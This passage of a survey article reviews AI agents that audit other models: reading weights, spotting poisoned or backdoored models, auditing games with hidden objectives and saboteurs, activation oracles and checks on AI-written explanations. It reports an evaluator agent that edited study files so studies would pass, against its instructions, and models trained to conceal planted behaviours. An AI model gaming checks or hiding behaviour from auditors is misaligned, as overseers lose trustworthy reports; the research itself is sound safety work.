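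In another experiment, the networks had learned four simple control tasks, and Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that the networks' size would not reveal the task. The padded size happened to match LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts, with high confidence. A second padded size happened to match a different benchmark, which became Claude's most common answer. In that version, Claude was right all seven times it mentioned unused inputs and wrong all 21 times it didn't. Claude could sometimes work out the task from the weights, but it usually didn't try because the size was familiar.

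The small language models show the same split. One attention head in each model copies repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it helps to predict "B". Claude included this head in its list in all 15 runs, using a published interpretability method that multiplies weight matrices. When asked which language the model was trained on, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, but only five of them used the English model. The copying head can be found from how the matrices fit together, but the training language is harder to recover once the layers that identify the characters are removed.

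Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and without tools or class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the rest for animals, and the last layer's weights separate the two groups. Claude found this split and identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence.

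Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The classifier was as accurate as before, and Claude still found that these four outputs belong together. But it named them by the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it called output 2 a bird when it was now an airplane. Every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

The test is demanding because a reader would have to follow a class from the pixels through every layer to name it correctly. Claude could have correctly reported that four outputs form a group of unknown meaning. Its answer would mislead a person checking it, because the split is correct and easy to verify. Claude made similar mistakes elsewhere. It read a 99.57%-accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photos, and used "frog" for an output favoured by a feature that was most active on trees. When the weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier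 were scrambled, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs with Claude, so they don't show how Astra would perform. But he found that Claude could do accurate arithmetic on the weights. It used the activation statistics stored in one network to work out that training had stopped after about three steps. He concludes that Claude combines calculations on the outer layers with memories of familiar datasets, and he found no sign that it traces the computation through the layers in between.

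### Picking out a suspicious model

An audit only has to determine whether something is wrong with a model, so an AI system might be able to do one without understanding the whole network. Unlike Astra, Claude found the sycophantic Gemma from the weights in 6 of 6 runs in Kundu's study. Kundu had also given it the vocabulary and the matching token embeddings, which help connect weights to words. The six runs cover only three pairs of models, so if Claude had guessed and repeated its guess for each pair, it would have had a one in eight chance of getting all six right.

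Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect hidden attacks by reading a model's weights. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters, poisoning one model in each pair so that it wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra had to identify the poisoned model without running any code. It was right 10 times out of 10 when the poisoned examples were mixed into the whole training run, and 7 times out of 10 when they were added in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

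Astra never found the keyword. In the successful runs, it mistook a few special tokens for the trigger because the poisoned model had learned something about them and the clean one hadn't. Normal text almost never contains these tokens, and they were probably part of the gibberish, which the attack draws from the whole vocabulary. For the model with extra training, Astra mostly concluded, again wrongly, that the attack makes the model stop writing early.

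The team next tested Astra on adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra picked the malicious adapter over a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they reused the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker. When the malicious adapters misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, no better than guessing.

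In all these tests, Astra had the information that one of the two models was bad. A real auditor would usually have one model, without a clean copy to compare it with, and would have to decide whether anything was wrong. Even a correct warning would be hard to act on if it described the wrong behaviour.

### The loop repair and gradient descent

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, got the most attention. The model tends to repeat "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. On the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra linked the looping to one direction that the neurons in layers 15 and 19 write into the running total. After Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.015% of the model, 33% of answers reached the limit. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк, a Russian business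 magazine.

Takehi and colleagues say that editing removed an obstacle but could not add a missing ability. Their control supports this, since Astra could not improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault.

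In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), independent researcher Hussamuddin Syed compared Astra's edit with gradient descent. He trained on the model's own correct answers and changed only the weights with the largest gradients. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0%, and changing 139,750 weights raised it to 45.5%. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. Gradient descent needed far fewer resources here, but it required correct answers to learn from and didn't explain the fault.

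Syed also trained weights at random positions. Training 1,398 of them gave a score of 16.3%, but training 139,750 gave 43.4%, almost as high as with carefully chosen weights. An edit as large as Astra's can therefore stop the loops even if nobody knows where they come from.

The edits also work in different places. Gradient descent put its smaller edits mostly in the first three layers, where they add a nearly constant push to the running total. In Kundu's study, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by editing the output end of the model, making its choice of words more random and changing how readily it writes "Wait" or ends its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the loops come from the part of the model that was edited, since edits to the early layers, the middle layers and the output all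 helped.

Even Astra's own edit does something different from removing the direction. If $W$ holds the output weights of the edited neurons and $u$ is the direction, with length 1, Syed found that the new weights are

$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\top} W$$

Subtracting $uu^{\top}W$ once would remove the part of each neuron's output that lies along $u$. Subtracting it six times multiplies that part by −5. For example, if $u$ is (1, 0), a neuron that wrote (0.2, 0.3) now writes (−1.0, 0.3). The edit reverses and amplifies the signal, so its success doesn't show what would happen if the signal were absent.

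Astra's diagnosis has some support, since the edited neurons write 40–56% more along $u$ in text where the model loops than in text where it finishes. Astra's edit also seems to do more than stop the model early. In Syed's tests, it scored 52.1% with the full limit of 32,768 tokens, against 45.7% for the gradient edit, but only 6.7% against 39.5% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Adding a half-strength gradient edit to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, so the two edits seem to help in different ways. Syed thinks Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons, while his gradient edit makes it stop once it is done.

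Astra probably found something connected with the loops, but that doesn't explain why the model loops. To explain it, a researcher would need a prediction that could fail, such as which prompts will cause loops or what happens when the signal is removed without being reversed. The higher maths score isn't a test of either prediction. It also isn't much higher than the 41.0% the unedited model scores with a simpler remedy, switching off its reasoning mode.

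A model can also repair a network without using what the old one had learned. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a study by Lehmann in which Astra tended to rebuild game-playing networks where Claude made small edits. It also reports a similar case of Oksanen's own, in which two AI models adapted a steering network with 253 weights to a tractor with slower steering, and the result worked on a real tractor. One model edited the trained network, and the other replaced it. A replacement can be excellent engineering and evidence that the AI understands steering, but it is little evidence that the AI understood the network it replaced.

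### Small networks and frontier models

Language models get worse at reading networks as the networks grow, even at sizes that are tiny by current standards. In a study by Liu and Yang that Oksanen cites, Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably, but did worse at 3,457. The limit depends on how much of the network the question involves. Astra succeeded with the 17,000-weight game-playing networks, where reading the first layer is often enough.

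Demonstrations on a single network can also make models look more reliable at reading weights than they are. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could interpret weights too. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled, so it got some information from the weights but was wrong in most runs.

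Meta's Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. That is over 900 times as many as the small Qwen model, and about 48 million times as many as a game-playing network. Printing weights as text doesn't scale to a network this large. In Kundu's most compact format, a weight takes about 2.6 tokens, so a model that can read a million tokens at once could read about 380,000 weights. Muse Spark's weights would have to be split into more than two million such inputs, and reading them all once would cost about $8.6 million at the $4 per million tokens that Kundu paid.

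With Python, an agent can compute on a whole matrix without printing it, which avoids the problem of space. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses this approach to let Astra edit a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. But even with tools, agents still have trouble understanding weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. During diagnosis, an agent that can't recognise an impossible repair may keep looking for a fault that isn't there.

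The AI models may also depend on methods that people have already worked out. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra's ability probably comes from training on people's earlier experiments. Claude's analysis of copying heads, which followed a published method, fits that view. If Barez is right, better models will probably get faster at the analyses researchers already know how to do. Fully explaining a frontier model is harder, because nobody has yet published a method for doing so.

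## Agents that use interpretability tools to audit a model

Besides examining a model's weights, auditors can question it, run it on any text and look inside it while it runs. This makes it harder to tell what the interpretability tools contribute, because an auditor may learn everything it needs by questioning the model.

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much interpretability tools help an auditor. One team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and an auditor who doesn't know what the problem is tries to find it. If an AI agent plays the game many times with a tool and many times without it, the difference between the success rates is the tool's uplift.

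### Anthropic's auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reused a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), in which human teams looked for a model's secret goal. Three of the four teams found it.

Anthropic's investigator agent can chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one published example, the agent suspected from interpretability evidence that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent won the game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) of at least one success, so if the pool contained more than four runs,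 pooling probably lost some correct answers.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were "key to winning". According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group slides about the work, the agent seemed to need at least one of the two. If so, an auditor who can search the training data may not have to look inside the model. Outside auditors rarely have that data, so interpretability could matter more to them. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

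Two other agents audit a model without examining its internals. One builds tests for a behaviour that a person has described, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to read the many transcripts it flags.

In a later blind test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training to hide what they were doing, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the auditors' questions.

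### How an activation oracle works

An SAE gives an agent a long list of features to interpret. An activation oracle instead answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving a copy of the subject model extra training. One of their test models plays Taboo: it gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", but never says the word. An auditor uses the oracle on it as follows:

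1. Run the Taboo model on a prompt that doesn't contain the secret, and record its activations at one or more tokens, halfway through its layers.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question, such as what the secret word is.
3. Run the oracle. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
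4. Read the oracle's answer, which it writes as ordinary text.

The third step rescales the recorded activation so that it is as strong as the oracle's own:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and $v$ is the recorded activation. If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 0.2), then $h'$ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Without rescaling $v$ to the length of $h$, a weak activation would hardly affect the oracle.

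The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about a model's instructions, given only activations from the conversation. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it uses a passage's activations to predict the words just before or after it, which requires no human labels. Training took 90 GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

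The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a secret instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. It also matched or beat the best questioning method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. An agent can still benefit from a tool that is wrong 79% of the time if it checks each guess, but otherwise the tool can badly mislead it.

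An oracle could also do well by reconstructing the input text and answering from that, which would add little for an auditor who can already read the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food correctly about 14% of the time, against 5% for models without oracle training. So the oracles do read some information that isn't in the text, though not reliably.

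Activation oracles aren't trained to express doubt, so they often answer when they should say they don't know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the oracles' free-text answers are too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report a concept still present in the activations.

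### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour either from documents describing it or from sample conversations displaying it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

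The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs on each model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Questioning | 58.0% |
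| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Questioning | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Questioning | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without a helper | Questioning | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic red-teaming program | Questioning | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Looking inside | 22.3% |

The helper model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. It raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points, even though it gives the agent no new kind of access.

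The agent had five tools for examining a model's internals: two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's final prediction. Their effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. On models trained on documents and then with the weaker method, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models trained on conversations with the weaker method, the tools made almost no difference. On models that had received the stronger training, they scored 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone.

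Those losses may be noise. There are 14 models of each type, so the chat-only rate for each type is based on 224 runs and has a standard error of about three points. The 6.7-point gain is roughly twice its likely error, so it is suggestive at best.

Interpretability tools clearly helped in the case of a model that was trained on documents and was sceptical of AI regulation. A chat-only agent noticed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. But two questioning tools that used a helper succeeded in 15. Another model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. No interpretability tool helped the agent find this. With a helper that generated the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic and the agent followed up on that.

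### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests activation oracles and two other tools on a different task. An agent has to predict whether editing the prompt would change an odd behaviour that a model shows naturally. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the correct prediction is that renaming them changes the behaviour.

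The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and gave the probability that a proposed edit would matter. In some set-ups it could also call a tool up to five times. The tools could only read activations, since an agent that could edit the prompt would simply test the edit instead of predicting its effect. The score was AUROC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
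|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to write a description of a given activation. None of the three tools helped any of the agents, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini. More tool calls made no difference. Letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings didn't help either.

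The agents used the tools, and this sometimes improved their answers. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model that can't write text for use in a chatbot, and the agent had to estimate the probability that Gemma would choose differently if the prompt required replies in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguishes models that can write from models that can't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

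In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

Overall, the autoencoder made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

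### Why the gains are small

Some planted behaviours are easy to find by asking, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason interpretability tools add little to chat. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, and in AuditBench the chat-only agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. If easy questioning were the main reason, the tools should help most where questioning fails. But on the hardest models, those trained on conversations and then with the stronger method, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

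There is better evidence that agents use the tools badly. In two thirds of the runs in which the agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did so. One model had learned to write code that merely passes the tests, and its SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Agents also misread measurements in *SAEScientist-Bench*. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better, though the much stronger agents in the 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues gained nothing from their tools.

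That study also suggests that the tools add little, at least for natural behaviours. The autoencoder's output described the causal link between the prompt and the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, but adding them to the agent's prediction from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's skill with the tool, so poor use of the tool can't explain the small gain.

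The tools may still be better at finding planted behaviours than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave a concept in the activations that doesn't appear in the conversation, such as the Taboo word. A natural behaviour usually comes from something in the prompt, which the auditor can already see. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may for this reason be easier to audit than problems that emerge more diffusely in training. Some tools could also be a source of ideas, but the evidence for this is weak too. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the models' first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts.

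### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the same auditor under four conditions. It would get chat alone, chat with a tool's raw output, or chat with the most relevant excerpts from that output, chosen by someone who knows the planted behaviour. The fourth condition is a control, in which the same person chooses excerpts in the same way from a model without the behaviour. It is needed because the choice of excerpts could reveal the answer even if the tool had found nothing. The table uses invented numbers to show the success rates each explanation would predict.

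| What the auditor gets | Questioning is enough | Agents use tools badly | Tools add little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Raw tool output | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Chosen excerpts | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Chosen excerpts from a clean model | 90% | 40% | 40% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. If excerpts from the right model help much more than excerpts from the clean one, the tool has found something that agents fail to use. The researchers should report each behaviour separately, because the answer could differ between them, and should use models trained in several ways, because AuditBench got different results for each training method.

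The scoring could follow a protocol from *How to train your model organism* (2026). One agent sees ten of a model's decisions and a tool's output, then writes down the rule it thinks the model follows. A second agent uses that rule to predict 90 new decisions. Simple methods that need no interpretability, such as looking up similar decisions, set the score that a tool has to beat. This would replace the ten guesses in AuditBench, which reward an auditor for naming many common problems.

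With AuditBench's 56 models and 16 runs per model for each of the four kinds of help, the experiment would take 3,584 runs per tool. That is less than a third of the roughly 11,600 runs that AuditBench needed for its 13 set-ups. The models and the agent are public, so most of the extra work would be choosing the excerpts, because someone would have to read each tool's output for every model.

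## How people can check explanations written by AI

An audit ends with a written claim about a model, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Sharkey and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. They say interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, partly because testing them takes a lot of time and thought. AI agents make the problem worse because they can write hypotheses much faster than people can test them.

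| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activations on new text | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Whether the network uses the part |
| Intervene and compare the effect with the prediction | Parts that are active but do nothing | Prompts outside the test |
| Try the explainer on planted mechanisms | Explainers that fail when the answer is known | Mechanisms unlike the planted ones |
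| Rerun the code behind the claim | Missing code, numbers that don't repeat, conclusions that contradict the results | Sound experiments with a wrong interpretation |
| Have a second AI argue against it | Untested alternatives and counterexamples | Faults that neither AI notices |
| Ask separate copies the same questions | Slips and invented details | Mistakes that the copies share |

### Predicting activations and effects

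Predicting activations works best when the tester writes text to fit the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit of GPT-4's labels. Even then, the result means little without a baseline. They also tested groups of neurons with similar labels, using a simple detector that combined the neurons' activations. With one neuron, the detector's F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With sixteen neurons, the score rose to 0.73, but the advantage over random neurons shrank because sixteen random neurons scored 0.69.

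An explanation can also depend on the choice of text. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. A tester should therefore use text from a different source than the explainer did. Such tests can also reveal errors in human explanations. A published analysis had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did not consistently find that pattern. When the researchers ran the model on 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

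Accurate predictions of activations don't show that the network uses the part, or even that it has learned anything, since labels for random networks can score well too. To find out, the tester has to change the activation. Huang and colleagues write the condition that an explanation must meet as

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

Here $b$ is the prompt the model is processing, $z$ is the value that neuron $a$ takes on another prompt $s$, and $\tau$ gives the model's answer. If a neuron's label is about years, $b$ might ask about 2023 and $s$ about 2000. GPT-4's labels mostly did no better than chance on this test. In the first layer, however, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

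An intervention can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task and still match it poorly on any single prompt. For example, if a circuit's output is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the others, its average error is zero. Changing activations can also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes an intervention that needs no human explanation to compare with. Its agent describes each attention head in a circuit and then sorts the heads into groups that supposedly do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, replacing the weights of one with those of the other should barely change the model's output. The researchers make two separate replacements, one for the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and one for the weights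 that decide what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement.

A silhouette score can check how an agent has grouped attention heads. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ the score is 0.75, and with the two distances reversed it is −0.75. On the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, random groups averaged −0.28, the published human grouping scored 0.21, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The agent's runs varied a lot, and the best reached 0.12, so the score could help someone choose among them. But it tests only the grouping, so it would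 be just as high if an agent put the right heads together and described their job wrongly.

### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test an explainer is to give it a problem that people have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this with six published circuit analyses, and its agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, came fairly close to the human accounts. But when the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for identifying indirect objects, it listed the attention heads and their jobs from memory. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and it still made mistakes, so nobody would have suspected from its answers that it already knew the circuit.

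To test whether the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed each result with a shuffled one, with $\alpha$ as the shuffled share. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a true value of 0.8 and a shuffled value of 0.1 become 0.45. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell sharply. The fall means the agent was using the evidence. Its steady accuracy at lower $\alpha$ is harder to interpret, because it could come from memory or from patterns that survived the noise.

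Planted mechanisms avoid the problem of memory. The 84 small transformers that tested the HYVE agent come from a collection called InterpBench. Each began as a program compiled into transformer weights. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a second transformer is trained to copy the compiled one. During training, matching activations are changed in both networks, and the second learns to respond as the first does, with a penalty if any part outside the planned circuit affects the output.

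Someone still has to decide whether a written description matches the known answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, the two AI graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models under test, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Two people therefore graded 68 of the descriptions as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

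$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two judges agree on 88% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.76. Kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the AI and human grades, so AI judges seem adequate when they have the right answer.

An explainer's score on planted mechanisms predicts how well it will explain a real network only if the real mechanism resembles the planted ones. These tests are therefore more useful for rejecting explainers than for approving them. An explainer that misreads a two-part circuit shouldn't be trusted with a frontier model, but one that reads it correctly may still fail there.

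### Rerunning the study

None of these checks helps if the code did something other than what the report describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and tries to repeat its results. It runs on Claude Code and records each step in notebooks.

Each study has to include a plan, a report, the code and data, and a walkthrough of the code. Specialised agents then answer yes-or-no questions in three areas:

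- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and does the code follow the plan? Is the effect large enough to matter? Does the report justify its choices and include error bars or a statistical test?
- **Reproducibility:** Does each block of code run and compute what it should? Can a fresh session of the same model repeat the study from the plan and code? This session can't see the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. Another agent compares the old and new results and accepts differences of up to 5%.
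- **Generalisability:** Does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new input? If the study proposes a method, does it work on a similar task? The agent gets three attempts to find a suitable model or input.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half repeating published work and half exploring open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from published human research. MechEvalAgent evaluated each study three times, and a study passed a question only if it passed in all three runs. Three authors also worked through the same checklist by hand, with one person checking each study.

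More than 90% of the studies failed at least one question on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. The most common coherence fault was reporting the main result without a measure of uncertainty, as all 20 AI-generated studies and four of the ten human ones did. In 23% of the studies, the code didn't follow the plan, and 23% left important choices or conclusions unjustified. The table shows some of the individual faults.

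| Study | Fault | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| AI: how a model completes acronyms | The code scored the circuit on the first 20 examples only, without saying so. The full data gave 0.72 instead of 0.66 | MechEvalAgent |
| AI: identifying indirect objects | The report claimed strong support for a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance | Both, but the human comment was vague |
| AI: following instructions in several languages | A neuron's reported effect of +0.13 came from the translation task alone, not the average over all tasks | Human |
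| Human: erasing concepts from a model | The code for two reported experiments was missing | Both |
| Human: tracking beliefs | A notebook file was damaged and would not open | Both |

The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others, for a total of 118. The formula biologists use to estimate an animal population from two independent counts gives a rough total of 87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153 failures, about 15 more than the 138 that the humans and MechEvalAgent found together. The true number is probably higher, because both used the same checklist and were likely to overlook the same things. However, some of the 51 failures that only MechEvalAgent reported may be false alarms or differences of interpretation. The human experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to build it.

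MechEvalAgent and the people gave the same answer on more than 80% of the questions. When Bai and colleagues let the system read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45%. Random guessing would agree with the human answer half the time on yes-or-no questions, so by this measure an AI that only reads a study gives almost no useful information. MechEvalAgent was also faster than people, even though it ran the code. People needed 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for AI-generated studies and about an hour for human ones.

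The headline failure rates are somewhat inflated. The system counted every block of code that crashed, although agents often fixed the error in the next block. Requiring a study to pass a question in all three runs is also strict. If each run independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound study on a question, the study has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of failing at least one run. When Bai and colleagues used the majority result of the three runs instead, agreement with the human reviewers rose to 89.4%. Human studies did only slightly better than AI studies, passing 79% of the questions compared with about 75%.

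A bigger worry is that the evaluator was biased towards passing studies. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's files so that it could pass it, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change. The evaluator also tended to give a pass when a question was unclear. The questions on generalisability were the easiest to satisfy because one example was enough. When testing generalisation to a new model, the evaluator sometimes checked only whether the early layers did a broadly similar job.

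Even a perfect rerun wouldn't show that an explanation is true. For example, the code from Mechanist's study of false beliefs could run without errors and give the same numbers every time, but the attention heads it found might still be resisting any false statement in the prompt, regardless of who believes it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing a check doesn't guarantee high quality, though they write that failing one points to a concrete weakness.

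### Critics and copies

A second AI can argue against an explanation and look for an interpretation that the first AI missed. This works because a good objection is often much easier to check than the explanation. If an explainer claims that a neuron detects days of the week, the critic can reply that the neuron does not activate on "Thursday", and a person can confirm this by running one sentence through the model.

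Objections are more useful when they come with a test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 explanations are false, and that a critic objects to 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It raises 80 correct objections and 90 mistaken ones, so more than half of its objections are mistaken, and it misses 20 false explanations. Requiring each objection to include a counterexample that someone can run should eliminate most of the 90 mistaken ones. Critics also need the power to stop a study. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the right points, but the agents responded by adding caveats to papers that needed new experiments.

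People can ask separate copies of an AI the same question and compare the answers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, this exposes Agent-4, because copies that can't coordinate contradict each other. The method can also reveal ordinary errors, much as repeating a measurement does. The three runs of MechEvalAgent gave the same answer more than 90% of the time on most questions, and Bai and colleagues suggest that people look first at the cases where the runs disagree.

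Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence if the copies share a cause of error. Suppose that something in the data misleads every copy on 5% of features, and that each copy independently makes mistakes on 5% of the rest. One copy is then wrong on 9.75% of features. A majority of three is wrong on at most 5.7%, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 5%. A different model may help more than another copy, as long as the same data doesn't mislead it too.

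### Checking 300 explanations out of a million

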